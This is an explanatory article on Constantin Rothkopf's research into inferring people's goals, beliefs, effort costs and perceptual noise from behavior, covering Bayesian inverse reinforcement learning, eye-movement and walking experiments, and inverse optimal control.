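# Constantin Rothkopf on inferring human goals from behavior and feedback

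## Constantin Rothkopf's career and his Bayesian method for inferring preferences

An AI system that learns from people has to assume how their behavior reflects their wishes. Which assumption should it make, and what does the system get wrong about people when that assumption is only roughly true?

Constantin Rothkopf, a cognitive scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Germany, builds mathematical methods for estimating what people wanted, believed and found burdensome from what they did. Most of this research is about vision and movement, but the same inference comes up when companies train chatbots on human ratings. Rothkopf co-organized a workshop on that connection in 2024.

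Rothkopf studied imaging science at the Rochester Institute of Technology, finishing in 2003, and then took a joint PhD in brain and cognitive sciences and computer science at the University of Rochester, with a thesis dated 2008 and the degree awarded in 2009. According to CMBB's *Curriculum vitae Prof. Constantin A. Rothkopf, PhD*, Rothkopf moved to the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies in 2008, led a group there on "beliefs, representations, and actions" from 2010, and spent a year as substitute professor in Osnabrück. TU Darmstadt appointed Rothkopf in 2013 and made the post a full professorship in 2021. Rothkopf became founding director of the university's Centre for Cognitive Science in 2016 and a founding member of hessian.AI, Hesse's centre for artificial intelligence, in 2020. In 2022 the European Research Council awarded Rothkopf almost two million euros over five years,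 according to TU Darmstadt's *ERC Grant for AI-project led by TU Professor Constantin Rothkopf* (2022). The grant funds ACTOR, a project on everyday sequences of action such as making a sandwich. According to TU Darmstadt's *ACTOR*, the project's aims include developing methods to infer people's perceptual uncertainties, their beliefs about a task, and their subjective costs and benefits.

In ProLOEWE's *Professors Dr. Kristian Kersting and Constantin A. Rothkopf, Ph.D*, an interview from October 2025, Rothkopf gave a reason for explaining behavior through goals rather than brain circuits. He said that nobody can trace billions of neurons to explain how a child on a bicycle avoids an obstacle, but one can say that the child saw the obstacle and decided to steer left. He added that cognitive scientists can also express such explanations as mathematics and algorithms.

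### Inferring rewards from behavior

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning to act for reward. A *reward function* assigns each situation or action a number representing how much the person values it. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Usually a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the analyst instead watches a demonstrator, who may be a person or a simulated agent, and infers the reward function from the behavior.

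This inference rarely has a single answer. A commuter who walks the long way through a park may like trees, dislike the main road, or not know about the shortcut. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that several reward functions can explain the same behavior equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. At the extreme, a reward function that values everything equally makes any behavior optimal.

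A Bayesian analyst therefore starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible reward functions, instead of picking one. The analyst then updates it using the observed behavior to get the *posterior*. A wide posterior means that many different reward functions fit the behavior. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir first treated inverse reinforcement learning this way in 2007, and Rothkopf took up the idea in 2011 with Christos Dimitrakakis, then at EPFL in Lausanne.

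### The 2011 method, step by step

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat inverse reinforcement learning as a case of preference elicitation, the old statistical task of finding out which outcomes a decision maker prefers and by how much. The demonstrator acts in a Markov decision process, where each action moves the world to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In the basic version, the analyst knows those probabilities and sees every state and action, but doesn't see the rewards.

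They assume the demonstrator cares about the discounted sum of future rewards, in which a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Given any candidate reward function, one can then compute a value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*, which is the discounted sum the demonstrator can expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterward.

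The prior over reward functions in their experiments was as noncommittal as they could make it, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for each entry. The link from rewards to behavior took more of a commitment. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did not want to assume that people always take the best action, so they used the *softmax choice model*, in which better actions are chosen more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their scaled value:

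P(a | s) = exp(η · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(η · Q(s, b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions *b* available in that state. The *inverse temperature* η sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the better action. Every action is equally likely at η = 0, and the demonstrator almost never errs when η is large. The analyst does not know η either, so η has its own prior, a gamma distribution with mean 1.

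Bayes' rule combines these pieces. The posterior probability of a reward function together with an inverse temperature is proportional to

prior(reward) × prior(η) × P(a₁ | s₁) × P(a₂ | s₂) × … × P(a_T | s_T)

where *T* is the number of observed steps. The probabilities with which the world moves from state to state drop out, because they are the same under every reward function.

No simple formula gives the resulting distribution, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis sample from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of exploring a distribution by a guided random walk. The computer draws a candidate reward function and a candidate η from the priors, solves the decision problem to get the values Q, converts these into a softmax policy, and calculates how probable the observed actions would be under that policy. If the candidate makes the actions more probable than the current one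 does, the walk moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the current one, and stays put if it doesn't move. (The paper's pseudocode also divides by the prior density, which looks like a mistake because the general formula beside it doesn't call for this.) They found 10,000 samples sufficient, with 2,000 steps for the walk to settle. The method's weakness is the amount of computation it needs, since it must solve a whole decision problem again for every candidate. Bajgar and colleagues give this as one reason such methods have had trouble scaling beyond small problems.

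### Strength of preference and reliability of choice

When a person chooses between two options, the softmax choice model can't separate how strongly they prefer one from how consistently they choose it. Suppose, in an invented example, that a person chooses between A and B ten times and takes A seven times. Under the model, the odds of choosing A over B equal exp(η × gap), where η is the inverse temperature and the gap is the value of A minus the value of B. The best estimate of η × gap is therefore ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If η is 1, the gap is 0.85, but if η is 3, the gap is only 0.28. The same choices could come from an erratic chooser with a strong preference or a careful one with a mild preference. A thousand more choices would give a more precise estimate of the product but still wouldn't determine η and the gap separately.

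This does little harm for one person whose reliability never changes. Multiplying all the values by the same number preserves the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so the best policy stays the same. But comparisons become ambiguous. Suppose a second person chooses A nine times in ten. The product is now ln 9, about 2.2, so the second person may care 2.6 times as much about A as the first, or may care exactly as much and choose 2.6 times as reliably. The same ambiguity arises when comparing one person's choices when rested and when tired.

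Where the choices don't determine the rewards and inverse temperature, a Bayesian estimate depends on the prior. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the gap between them is at most 1, so an inverse temperature below 0.85 cannot produce A 70 percent of the time. Above 0.85, the estimate relies on the gamma prior. In their second paper of 2011, the two researchers used a tighter prior, under which the rewards of all states sum to 1, and listed a clear separation of rewards from inverse temperature among its advantages. Requiring the rewards to sum to 1 sets a convention for their scale, but separating them from inverse temperature still depends on the priors. In the example, rewards of 0.92 and 0.08 with an inverse temperature of 1, and rewards of 0.64 and 0.36 with an inverse temperature of 3, both sum to 1 and both give A about 70 percent of the time.

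A more promising approach is to measure something besides the choice. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note that a binary choice conveys the direction of a preference but not its strength, which matters when a system must weigh a risky option against a safe, mediocre one. They use response times as a further signal, because people often answer faster when they strongly prefer one option. This signal is noisy because some people are quicker than others and some questions take longer to read, so they compare response times only within similar groups of answers, such as those of a single annotator. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices and response times in one model, where the difference in reward sets the strength of the preference and a separate barrier sets how cautious the person is before answering. Without response times, that model reduces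 to the Bradley-Terry model, the softmax choice model for two options.

### Tests on simulated demonstrators

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested their method on two kinds of artificial problems, random decision problems and random mazes. In the decision problems, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the possible states, with some overlap. In the mazes, the agent moved on a grid with walls, and a chosen move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise sent the agent to a random neighboring square. They averaged their results over 100 runs, each with a new environment and a demonstrator whose true rewards they knew.

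The comparison covered three earlier methods. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's linear programming method seeks rewards that maximize the margin between the best action and the second best. Policy Walk is Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method from 2007. MWAL, by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, treats learning from a demonstrator as a game and optimizes for the worst case. For each method, the experimenters summed, over all states, how far the learned policy's value fell below the best possible value under the demonstrator's true rewards.

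The policies built on the inferred rewards did better than the demonstrator's own, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. This is possible because a softmax demonstrator sometimes takes a worse action by chance, while an analyst who recovers the rewards can compute the best action in each state and always take it. A second sampler, which also estimated the sequence of rewards the demonstrator had received, improved on the demonstrator less consistently. MWAL stayed close to the demonstrator but never did better, and the other two methods brought no improvement on average and were often much worse. Reviewers objected that the measure of loss, which weights all states equally, might be biased. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replied that on inspection the policies from their main sampler strictly dominated.

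This result may not carry over to people, because the demonstrators were programs. They followed the softmax model exactly, using the true values, and their rewards came from the same family of distributions as the prior. The experiment therefore shows that the method can remove errors of the kind it assumes, but human errors may be different. Someone who avoids a good shortcut out of habit, or because they misjudge its length, makes the same error every time. The sampler would tend to infer that they dislike the shortcut, and the "improved" policy would then avoid it even more consistently than they did.

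### Demonstrators with different goals

The first paper assumed one demonstrator with one reward function. Behavioral experiments usually involve many people, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) extended the method to them in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. In their hierarchical model, each demonstration has its own reward function and inverse temperature, drawn from an unknown population distribution. The analyst infers this distribution and the individual values together. Data from other participants can then help the analyst interpret someone whose own record may be short, while still allowing that person's preferences to differ from theirs.

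The main test again used random decision problems. The experimenters drew the rewards for 20 tasks from a common population and gave the method one 50-step demonstration of each task from a softmax demonstrator. They compared the hierarchical model with the original one, which pooled all the demonstrations under a single reward function. The pooled model could still find policies better than the demonstrators', but the hierarchical model did clearly better, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks.

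The pooled model got slowly worse as tasks were added, although more data normally help. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf attributed this to the assumption of a common reward function. If half the demonstrators head for the left side of a room and half for the right, the pooled model has to fit one reward function to both groups, and each new demonstrator adds evidence for a compromise that may describe nobody. An AI developer who fits one reward function to many people's judgements makes the same assumption.

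Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also criticized the softmax itself, calling the choice of such a form "rather awkward and hard to justify". An analyst seldom has reason to believe that errors fall off exponentially with lost value, but may well have a rough idea of how good a demonstrator is. So they proposed putting the prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator is. A policy is ε-optimal for a reward function if its value in every state is less than ε below the best achievable value. The analyst first uses the observed actions alone to infer which policies the demonstrator might be following. For each of these policies and each candidate reward function, the computer then finds the largest shortfall in any state. A prior on ε, such as one that makes large shortfalls exponentially less likely, converts these shortfalls into probabilities for the reward functions.

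The optimality prior avoids the softmax formula, but under this prior no behavior counts as evidence against a reward function that values every state equally, because every policy is optimal for that function. Under the softmax model, consistent choices are evidence against it, because the model predicts that an indifferent person chooses at random. With the optimality prior, an analyst has to limit such empty explanations through the initial weights on reward functions.

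The evidence for the proposal is also thin. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tried it only on a chain of five states, where it did consistently better than plain imitation of the demonstrator. The softmax version converged slowly there, but they traced this to inefficient sampling, which is a computational rather than a psychological problem. For the 20-task test, they returned to softmax demonstrators.

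The softmax is still the usual choice fifteen years later. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) describes a successor to the hierarchical model, in which experts may have different reward functions and each follows a softmax policy. Bajgar and colleagues use the same formula and call it standard. Their method largely overcomes the computational limits of 2011 by replacing random sampling with a faster approximation, and it learns from the raw pixels of two Atari games. The experts in those games were trained programs that chose their actions by the softmax rule.

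## Experiments on walking, looking and judging physical objects

The simulated demonstrators of 2011 pursued one reward function and saw their world perfectly. People on a sidewalk pursue several goals at once, see sharply only where they look, and act on guesses about how heavy or slippery things are. Rothkopf and his co-authors built these features into models of walking, looking and handling objects, and each feature changes what an observer should conclude from the same behavior.

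### Walking with several goals

A person walking down a street may want to stay on the sidewalk, reach a shop door and avoid bumping into anyone. A single reward function would have to cover every combination of positions relative to the sidewalk, the door and the other people, and each added goal multiplies the number of combinations. In *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior* (2013), Rothkopf and Dana Ballard, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, instead split the walker's behavior into modules, each a small decision problem with its own state and reward. The obstacle module, for instance, tracks only the distance and direction of an obstacle, and its reward depends only on not hitting it.

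All modules share one body, so the walker has to settle on a single action. The walker does this by adding up the modules' values:

Q(s, a) = w₁ · Q₁(s₁, a) + w₂ · Q₂(s₂, a) + w₃ · Q₃(s₃, a)

Here s₁ is the state of module 1, Q₁(s₁, a) is the value of action *a* for that module if its reward is set to 1, and w₁ is the module's weight, or how much its goal matters to the walker. The weights sum to 1. The walker picks an action by the softmax choice model, and the analyst searches for the weights that make the observed actions most probable.

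Multiplying a module's reward by a positive number multiplies all its values by the same number, so the computer can solve each module once, with a reward of 1, and then only has to find three weights. This removes the main computational burden of the 2011 method. The problems are also much smaller, since three modules with 121 states each have 363 states in total, while the combined problem has 121³, or more than 1.7 million. Rothkopf and Ballard knew of no method at the time that could infer a reward function for the combined problem.

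In exchange, the analyst must know in advance where each reward lies and describe the world in the same terms as the walker does. The modules must also be independent, so that their rewards can be added together. This would fail for someone who wants to reach the shop door only if nobody is standing near it. In support of modules, Rothkopf and Ballard cite an experiment in which people chose with both hands at once and received a separate reward for each hand. A model that valued each hand's movement separately described the choices better, and brain activity reflected the separate values.

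Rothkopf and Ballard also seem to make a mistake in the derivation. They replace the softmax over the summed values with a product of separate softmaxes, one for each module, and the two are not equal. The product treats every step as if each module had chosen it independently. A step that takes a walker around an obstacle and away from a target therefore lowers the target's estimated weight, even if the step was a sensible compromise between the two goals.

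Rothkopf and Ballard gave a simulated walker known goal weights, let it walk along a sidewalk with targets and obstacles, and tried to recover the weights from its steps. The estimates were fairly close. In 100 simulations for each set of weights, the root-mean-square error was around 0.1 for most sets but reached as much as 0.3. Adding a penalty that favors a small number of active goals brought the error below 0.15 for almost all sets. However, they chose the strength of this penalty by checking which value came closest to the true weights, which are unknown for a human walker. An error of 0.15 is also enough to reverse the order of two goals weighted 0.3 and 0.2. A single 40-meter walk gave reasonably accurate estimates, but the estimates were well off when there were fewer than about 20 targets or obstacles along the way.

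The simulations make a good case against relying on average paths. When the avatar's only reward was for avoiding obstacles, it wandered in different directions on different runs, although its weights never changed. An observer who averaged those runs would get a path that reveals little about the goal. Older models of steering, in which targets attract walkers and obstacles repel them, are simpler and reproduce people's average paths well. Rothkopf and Ballard did not compare the two approaches on human walkers, so someone who only needs to predict an average path has no reason yet to give up the older models.

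In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (2018), Zhang and colleagues, including Rothkopf and Ballard, applied the modular approach to people walking in virtual reality. They estimated both a reward and a discount factor (the γ of the 2011 method) for each module. As an invented example, suppose a walker has a discount factor of 0.5 for obstacles and 0.9 for targets. An obstacle three steps away counts for 0.5³, or about 13 percent of its full weight, while a target at the same distance counts for 73 percent. An observer who assumed one discount factor for everything would see this person walk straight toward a distant obstacle and might conclude that they don't mind collisions.

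*Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) reviews studies of people hiking over rugged ground. Walkers took longer routes if the direct one involved larger changes in height, and how far they were willing to detour depended on their leg length. An observer who ignored leg length could wrongly conclude that walkers who chose different routes had different preferences.

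People do not always end up where they meant to go. In the triangle completion task, participants walk to three objects in turn and then try to return to where they found the first. Kessler, Frankenstein and Rothkopf (2024) modeled this as planning under *partial observability*, which means that the agent gets only noisy or incomplete signals about the state of the world. The simulated walker plans with an uncertain internal map and updates it along the way. According to Rothkopf and Hayhoe, the model reproduced the paths, errors and variability in three earlier studies from three laboratories with one set of parameters. Psychologists had described separate strategies for such tasks, including steering by landmarks and keeping track of one's own movements. The model produces these strategies without any rule for switching between them, and which one appears depends on which information is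 most reliable at the time. An observer who left out the uncertain map would mistake every wrong endpoint for a place the person wanted to reach.

### Choosing where and when to look

People see fine detail only in an area about one degree wide at the center of gaze. While they look at one thing, they become less certain about everything else. The usefulness of a glance therefore depends on what the person already knows and where they will look next. This makes looking a sequence of decisions, much like walking.

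Rothkopf, Ballard and Mary Hayhoe, a vision scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reported in 2007 that the task strongly affects these decisions. *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior* (Rothkopf and Ballard, 2010) describes a related experiment from 2009, in which people walked through a virtual environment where they had to pick up some objects as litter and avoid others as obstacles. The objects had identical shapes and differed only in color. People looked at the center of an object when they were going to pick it up and at its edges when they were going to avoid it. A long look doesn't necessarily mean that a person likes an object, since people also look at objects to avoid them.

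David Hoppe and Rothkopf studied the timing of eye movements in 2016. Hoppe's doctoral thesis, *Eye movements in dynamic environments* (2019), which Rothkopf supervised, describes the study in detail. Participants watched two dots, too far apart to monitor both at once, and pressed a button when they noticed that one had briefly disappeared. The disappearance was equally likely on either side. It lasted about 0.15, 0.75 or 1.5 seconds, and each side kept its typical duration for a block of 20 trials. The analysis covers eight of the ten participants because the eye-tracking data from the other two were too poor.

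At the start of a block, participants divided their time evenly. Within five to ten trials they were looking longer at the side with the shorter disappearances, which are easier to miss. This improved their detection rate in the hard blocks, but in the easy blocks they got slightly worse with practice.

An ideal observer model, which only maximizes the chance of detection, can't explain this. Hoppe and Rothkopf added uncertainty about elapsed time, variability in how long people keep their eyes on one spot, a minimum time for processing what they see, and a penalty for switching gaze. They compared versions of the model using the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a correction for the number of parameters. Leaving out the switching penalty worsened the score by 128 points, and leaving out the variability worsened it by 184. Even the best reduced model, the one without uncertainty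 about time, was about 10,000 times less probable than the full model.

The switching cost explains the decline in the easy blocks. Once participants had learned that the disappearances were long, they could switch less often and still detect most of them. Rothkopf and Hayhoe put the cost at about 1.55 percentage points of detection probability for each gaze shift avoided. An observer who ignored this cost would attribute the decline to carelessness or a loss of interest in the task.

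This approach risks circularity, because almost any behavior looks optimal if the analyst can add a cost to explain it. Hoppe and Rothkopf had no independent evidence on the shape of the cost, so they assumed a curve and fitted it to the data. They also pooled the data across participants, so the result is an estimate for the group. The best evidence for the model is that, with parameters fitted only to the second half of each block, it reproduced the main features of the learning in the first half without any new parameters.

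In *Multi-step planning of eye movements in visual search*, Hoppe and Rothkopf (2019) asked whether people plan more than one eye movement ahead. Sixteen participants looked for a target hidden in an irregular shape on a screen. They could see its whole outline, but the target became visible only when they looked within 6.5 degrees of it. In some blocks they had time for one eye movement, and in others for two.

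A one-step searcher makes each look as useful as possible by itself. It picks the first location x₁ that maximizes P(correct | x₁) and only then looks for the best second location. A planner chooses both locations together to cover as much of the shape as possible, maximizing P(correct | x₁, x₂). If the shape is a narrow strip 26 degrees long that bulges slightly in the middle, the best single look is at the middle and covers about half the strip. This leaves a quarter uncovered at each end, and the second look can reach only one of them. A planner looks at the middle of the left half and then the middle of the right half, and covers nearly everything.

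Hoppe and Rothkopf used the two models to select four shapes. For two of the shapes, the models predicted different first looks when participants had time for two looks, and for the other two they predicted the same first look. Participants changed their first look only on the two shapes where the planning model predicted they would. Overall, the planning model beat the one-step model by 139 points on the Bayesian information criterion, another score that penalizes extra parameters. The experimenters regarded a difference above 4.6 as decisive. Even without any fitted parameters, the planning model did better than a one-step model that included a cost for long eye movements and other known limits of the visual system.

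The estimate of how much participants disliked long eye movements also depended on the model. Under the planning model, participants gave up 0.34 percentage points of detection performance to shorten an eye movement by one degree, compared with 0.69 under the one-step model. An observer who wrongly assumes that people look only one move ahead would therefore conclude from the same data that they dislike long eye movements about twice as much as they really do.

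The experiment covered only two eye movements and four hand-picked shapes, and it artificially limited what people could see. Hoppe and Rothkopf acknowledge that planning may not explain other kinds of search. The one-step rule was just as good as planning on two of the four shapes. Simpler accounts also hold up well in longer, freer searches. *Saccade crossing avoidance as a visual search strategy* (2025) analyzes 45-second viewings of *Where's Waldo?* pictures and describes visual search as seemingly largely random, apart from biases that depend on where the eyes have already been.

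Other experimenters have found people choosing inefficient eye movements. Hoppe and Rothkopf suggest that some of those people may have been planning several movements ahead, while the experimenters compared them with an ideal that considers only the next one. This could explain some cases but not all, because people have also chosen poorly in games that rewarded good choices but allowed only one eye movement, where planning ahead makes no difference.

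In *Improving saliency models’ predictions of the next fixation with humans’ intrinsic cost*, Kadner, Thomas and colleagues (2023) later measured the cost of eye movements separately from the behavior it was meant to explain. In their task, people repeatedly chose between two targets by looking at the one they preferred. From 70,643 gaze shifts by 14 people, the researchers estimated how the cost depends on the target's distance, its direction, and the change of direction from the previous eye movement. They then combined this cost with saliency maps, which predict which parts of an image will attract attention, and with a map of where the person has already looked.

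The combination improved five saliency models' predictions of where people would look next on three sets of images. This supports the idea that the costs carry over from one task to another, although the record of earlier looks also contributed to the improvement. Kadner and colleagues used a one-step rule. Full planning would have required knowledge that nobody has about free viewing, such as how uncertain people are about each part of an image for every purpose they might have. The one-step rule can still be useful for predicting how people look at photographs, even though it fails to explain how they search a carefully chosen shape.

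Rothkopf and Hayhoe now treat everyday looking and moving as planning under partial observability. They acknowledge that models trained on large collections of eye movements also predict gaze successfully, but they prefer models with interpretable parameters, such as sensory noise or the cost of a glance, because researchers can compare these across people and tasks. They leave open how many gaze shifts people can plan ahead and under what conditions people plan them at all.

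### Judging physical objects

A fielder running to catch a fly ball could predict where it will land from the laws of physics or follow a simple rule. For example, the fielder could run so that the ball's image rises at a steady speed, or keep the ball in a constant direction. In 2016, Belousov, Neumann, Rothkopf and Peters compared such rules with a planning model, using simulations without human participants. Their simulated fielder controls both running and gaze, sees the ball with noise and delay, and tries to maximize the chance of a catch.

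As Rothkopf and Hayhoe recount, this fielder ended up obeying all four of the main rules in the literature whenever there was time to keep watching the ball, even though the model contains none of the angles that the rules refer to. A fielder who follows one of the rules therefore loses little in those conditions, and an observer can't tell from an ordinary catch whether the fielder is following a rule or planning. The two accounts differ when the ball comes from behind and flies over the fielder's head, because the planning model predicts that fielders will alternate between watching the ball and watching where they are going, which the simple rules do not predict.

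Friction slows a sliding object at a constant rate, so the starting speed it needs to reach a target at distance *d* is proportional to √d. For an object of mass *m*, the push needed is proportional to m√d. An object that is twice as heavy needs twice the push, but a target twice as far away needs only about 1.4 times the push. Someone who doubled the push to double the distance would send the object four times as far. A sliding task can therefore be used to test whether people take the physics into account or use a simple proportional rule.

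Rothkopf's group at TU Darmstadt has published several studies on physical judgement. Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf reported in 2020 that people who have worked out the masses of objects apply this knowledge to a new task in which they have to act on the objects, and do so in line with Newtonian physics. In 2021 they reported similar agreement in more natural physical interactions. People could match the physics by using a well-practiced rule of thumb rather than calculating with Newton's laws, just as the simulated fielder's behavior fit rules that were not part of its design.

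An observer who ignored people's beliefs about mass would misread many failures. Someone who pushes a glass off the far end of a counter may have wanted it to go that far, or may have pushed too hard because they thought it was full. The push looks the same in both cases, so the observer has to infer what the person believed about the glass from other evidence, such as what the person had seen happen to it earlier.

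The best place to aim depends on the consequences of missing. If a glass that stops short does no harm but one that falls off the edge breaks, it makes sense to aim short. Tatai, Straub and Rothkopf reported in *Intuitive sensorimotor decisions under risk take Newtonian physics into account* (2025) that people allow for the physics in such decisions. An observer who took the glass's average stopping point as the person's goal would put the goal too far from the edge.

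In another study from 2025, Tatai, Ürüm, Eckstein and Rothkopf found that physical reasoning helped people transfer what they had learned about an object's mass, but not about how their own movements control the object. A person who handles a familiar object badly with an unfamiliar control may therefore still know how heavy it is. An observer who attributed the poor handling to a false belief about the object's weight would then be trying to correct a belief that was already right.

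## Separating what people want from noise, effort and uncertainty

Someone who handles a familiar object badly may have a false belief about it, shaky hands or little interest in doing better. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs one model that includes all of them. Rothkopf's group builds such models with *inverse optimal control*, which infers a person's costs, noise and other properties from continuous movements, assuming that the person controls them nearly optimally. The inferred *cost function* describes what the person tries to keep small, such as error or effort. It is the same idea as the rewards inferred by the 2011 method, with the sign reversed.

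### A detour to the light

In the light-dark task, an agent has to reach a target in a dark room where the only light is in a different direction. The agent goes to the light first, then to the target. An onlooker can't tell from this whether the agent likes the light or needs it to find out where it is. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) asked whether an analyst could tell the difference from the agent's path, in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*.

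Three equations describe the task. The state equation gives the agent's next position, and in its simplest form it is

x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + movement noise

where x_t is the position at time *t* and u_t is the movement command. The agent never sees x_t itself. It gets a noisy observation

y_t = x_t + σ · d_t · w_t

where d_t is the horizontal distance from the light, w_t is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets how quickly vision gets worse with distance. The agent tries to minimize the expected value of

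J = (x_T − p)² + Σ_t [½ u_t² + c · d_t²]

The first term penalizes ending up away from the target *p*. Inside the sum, ½u_t² penalizes effort and *c* penalizes being away from the light. An agent with *c* above zero likes the light for its own sake.

In the simulation, σ was 0.2 and *c* was 0, so the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 at distance 5 and 0.2 at distance 1. Averaging *n* independent readings divides the standard deviation by √n, so the agent would need 25 readings at distance 5 to match one at distance 1. With only one reading, its expected squared miss would be about 1.0 at distance 5 and 0.04 at distance 1. A detour that takes less than 0.96 in extra effort would then be worthwhile, even for an agent that doesn't care about light.

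The researchers simulated 100 paths and estimated *c*, σ and *p* from the paths alone. They compared their method with a baseline from a common family of inverse reinforcement learning methods. The baseline treats all variability as randomness in the choice of action, much like the softmax choice model, and has no model of what the agent can see. Both methods recovered the target, but the baseline's estimated cost function also included a preference for the lit side of the room, which the agent didn't have. The new method's estimates of *c* and σ were close to the true values.

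The baseline goes wrong because an agent that always knows where it is would take the detour only if it valued being near the light for its own sake. The baseline can therefore fit the path only by raising *c*. This error would matter if conditions changed. If someone lit the whole room evenly, the original agent would go straight to the target, but a robot trained on the baseline's cost function would still detour past the old lamp.

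### Tracking a belief about a belief

The agent and the researcher face different problems. The agent knows its own goals but is unsure where it is. It keeps a running best guess, x̂_t, and in the simplest case updates it and acts on it as follows, with positions measured from the target:

x̂_{t+1} = x̂_t + u_t + K_t · (y_t − x̂_t)

u_t = −L_t · x̂_t

K_t determines how much a new observation changes the agent's belief, and L_t determines how strongly the agent acts on that belief. For any given costs and noise levels, control theory gives optimal or near-optimal values for both.

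The researcher sees where the agent really is, but not what it observes, believes or commands. This makes it hard to calculate how probable a path is. Two agents at the same spot may go in different directions because they had different glimpses of the room earlier, so the next step depends on the whole history and not just on the current position. The solution is for the researcher to keep a probability distribution over what the agent believes. For each candidate set of costs and noise levels, the calculation runs like this:

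1. Work out the K_t and L_t that a nearly optimal agent with these costs and noise levels would use.
2. Start with a normal distribution over the agent's initial belief.
3. From the agent's position and this distribution, predict its next position and next belief together. The two have to go together because the next position depends on the belief as well as on the current position.
4. Calculate how probable the agent's actual next position was under this prediction.
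5. Use that position to revise the distribution over the belief, since a step to the left suggests that the agent thinks the target is on the left. Then go back to step 3.

Multiplying the probabilities from step 4 gives the likelihood of the whole path. The computer then searches for the costs and noise levels that maximize that likelihood.

For a jointed arm or a walker who turns, step 3 has no exact formula. Straub and colleagues therefore replace the curved relationships with straight-line approximations around the observed path. This makes the method fast, with average fitting times between half a minute and two and a half minutes on one processor core, but it requires beliefs to be roughly normally distributed. Someone who thinks their keys are either in the kitchen or in the car has a belief with two peaks, and a single bell curve would be centered between them, where the person doesn't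 expect the keys to be. The researcher must also know the equations of motion and the form of the noise, and the approximate control method must be able to solve the agent's problem.

They tested the method on four tasks, each with two unknown costs and two unknown noise levels. For each task, they simulated 100 agents and 50 paths per agent. In reaching with a two-jointed arm, the median relative error was 0.11, compared with 0.93 for the baseline. In navigation, it was 0.31 compared with 1.99, so the baseline's typical estimate was off by about twice the true value. All the data were simulated, although they call reaching and navigation "human behavioral tasks".

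The new method had two advantages in the comparison. The simulated agents followed its assumptions, and half of the unknowns were noise levels, which earlier methods like the baseline were not meant to estimate. The second advantage does not explain the light-dark result, because there the baseline also got the agent's costs wrong. All of these tests had few unknowns. The researchers doubt that the method would work with many, since the search could get stuck and different combinations of costs and noise might explain the same path equally well.

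### Noise that grows with the movement

The idea of tracking the agent's belief in this way comes from an earlier paper. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, developed it to deal with *signal-dependent noise*, which is variability that grows with the size of a movement command or a sensory signal. Hard throws scatter more than gentle ones, and people's estimates of long distances vary more than their estimates of short ones. In one dimension, the state equation becomes

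x_{t+1} = A · x_t + B · u_t + v · ξ_t + k · u_t · ε_t

where *A* and *B* describe how the body moves, ξ_t and ε_t are standard normal draws, and the last term is the noise that grows with the command. The observation equation gets a similar term that grows with x_t. The cost at each step is q · x_t² + r · u_t², where *q* is the price of error and *r* is the price of effort.

Looking at a single step shows why an analyst can't leave this noise out. If the person knows their position *x*, the expected cost of a command *u*, counting the effort and the error that follows, is

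q · (A · x + B · u)² + q · v² + (r + q · k²) · u²

The noise adds *q* · *k*² to the penalty on effort, *r*. In an invented example with *q* = 1, *r* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.5, the person moves as gently as someone with steady hands and an effort penalty of 0.35. An analyst who ignored the noise could conclude that the person dislikes effort 3.5 times as much as they do, when they are mostly being careful.

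Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf measured the size of such errors on simulated reaching movements with three unknown costs: effort, and speed and acceleration at the end of the movement. The root-mean-square error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027 when the model included signal-dependent noise and 1.766 when it left this noise out. If these are natural logarithms, the errors are about 3 percent and almost a factor of six. Replacing the signal-dependent noise with constant noise of the same average size gave an error of 0.702, or about a factor of two. Even that version had an advantage it wouldn't have with real data, where the researcher wouldn't know the average noise without knowing the true costs.

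Schultheis and colleagues also applied the method to real reaching movements by a rhesus macaque, which moved its hand from a central point to a target and held it there for a reward. The recordings contained only hand positions, so the method also had to infer speed and acceleration. Movements simulated with the estimated costs looked convincingly like the real ones. This is a weak test, though, because nobody knows the monkey's true costs and the team took the dynamics and noise as given. A good match shows that the estimated costs could have produced the movements, but other costs combined with different noise might have produced them too.

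### People tracking a moving target

The method's most direct test on people involved measuring eyesight. In a standard psychophysical experiment, participants make hundreds of two-way choices, such as comparing the positions of two blobs that appear one after the other. In 2015, Kathryn Bonnen and colleagues instead had people follow a randomly moving blob with a computer mouse. This took far less time but gave much higher estimates of perceptual uncertainty than the standard task. They analyzed the tracking data with a Kalman filter, which calculates the best running estimate of a position from noisy observations. The filter models only perception, so any delay or wobble in the hand counts as poor vision.

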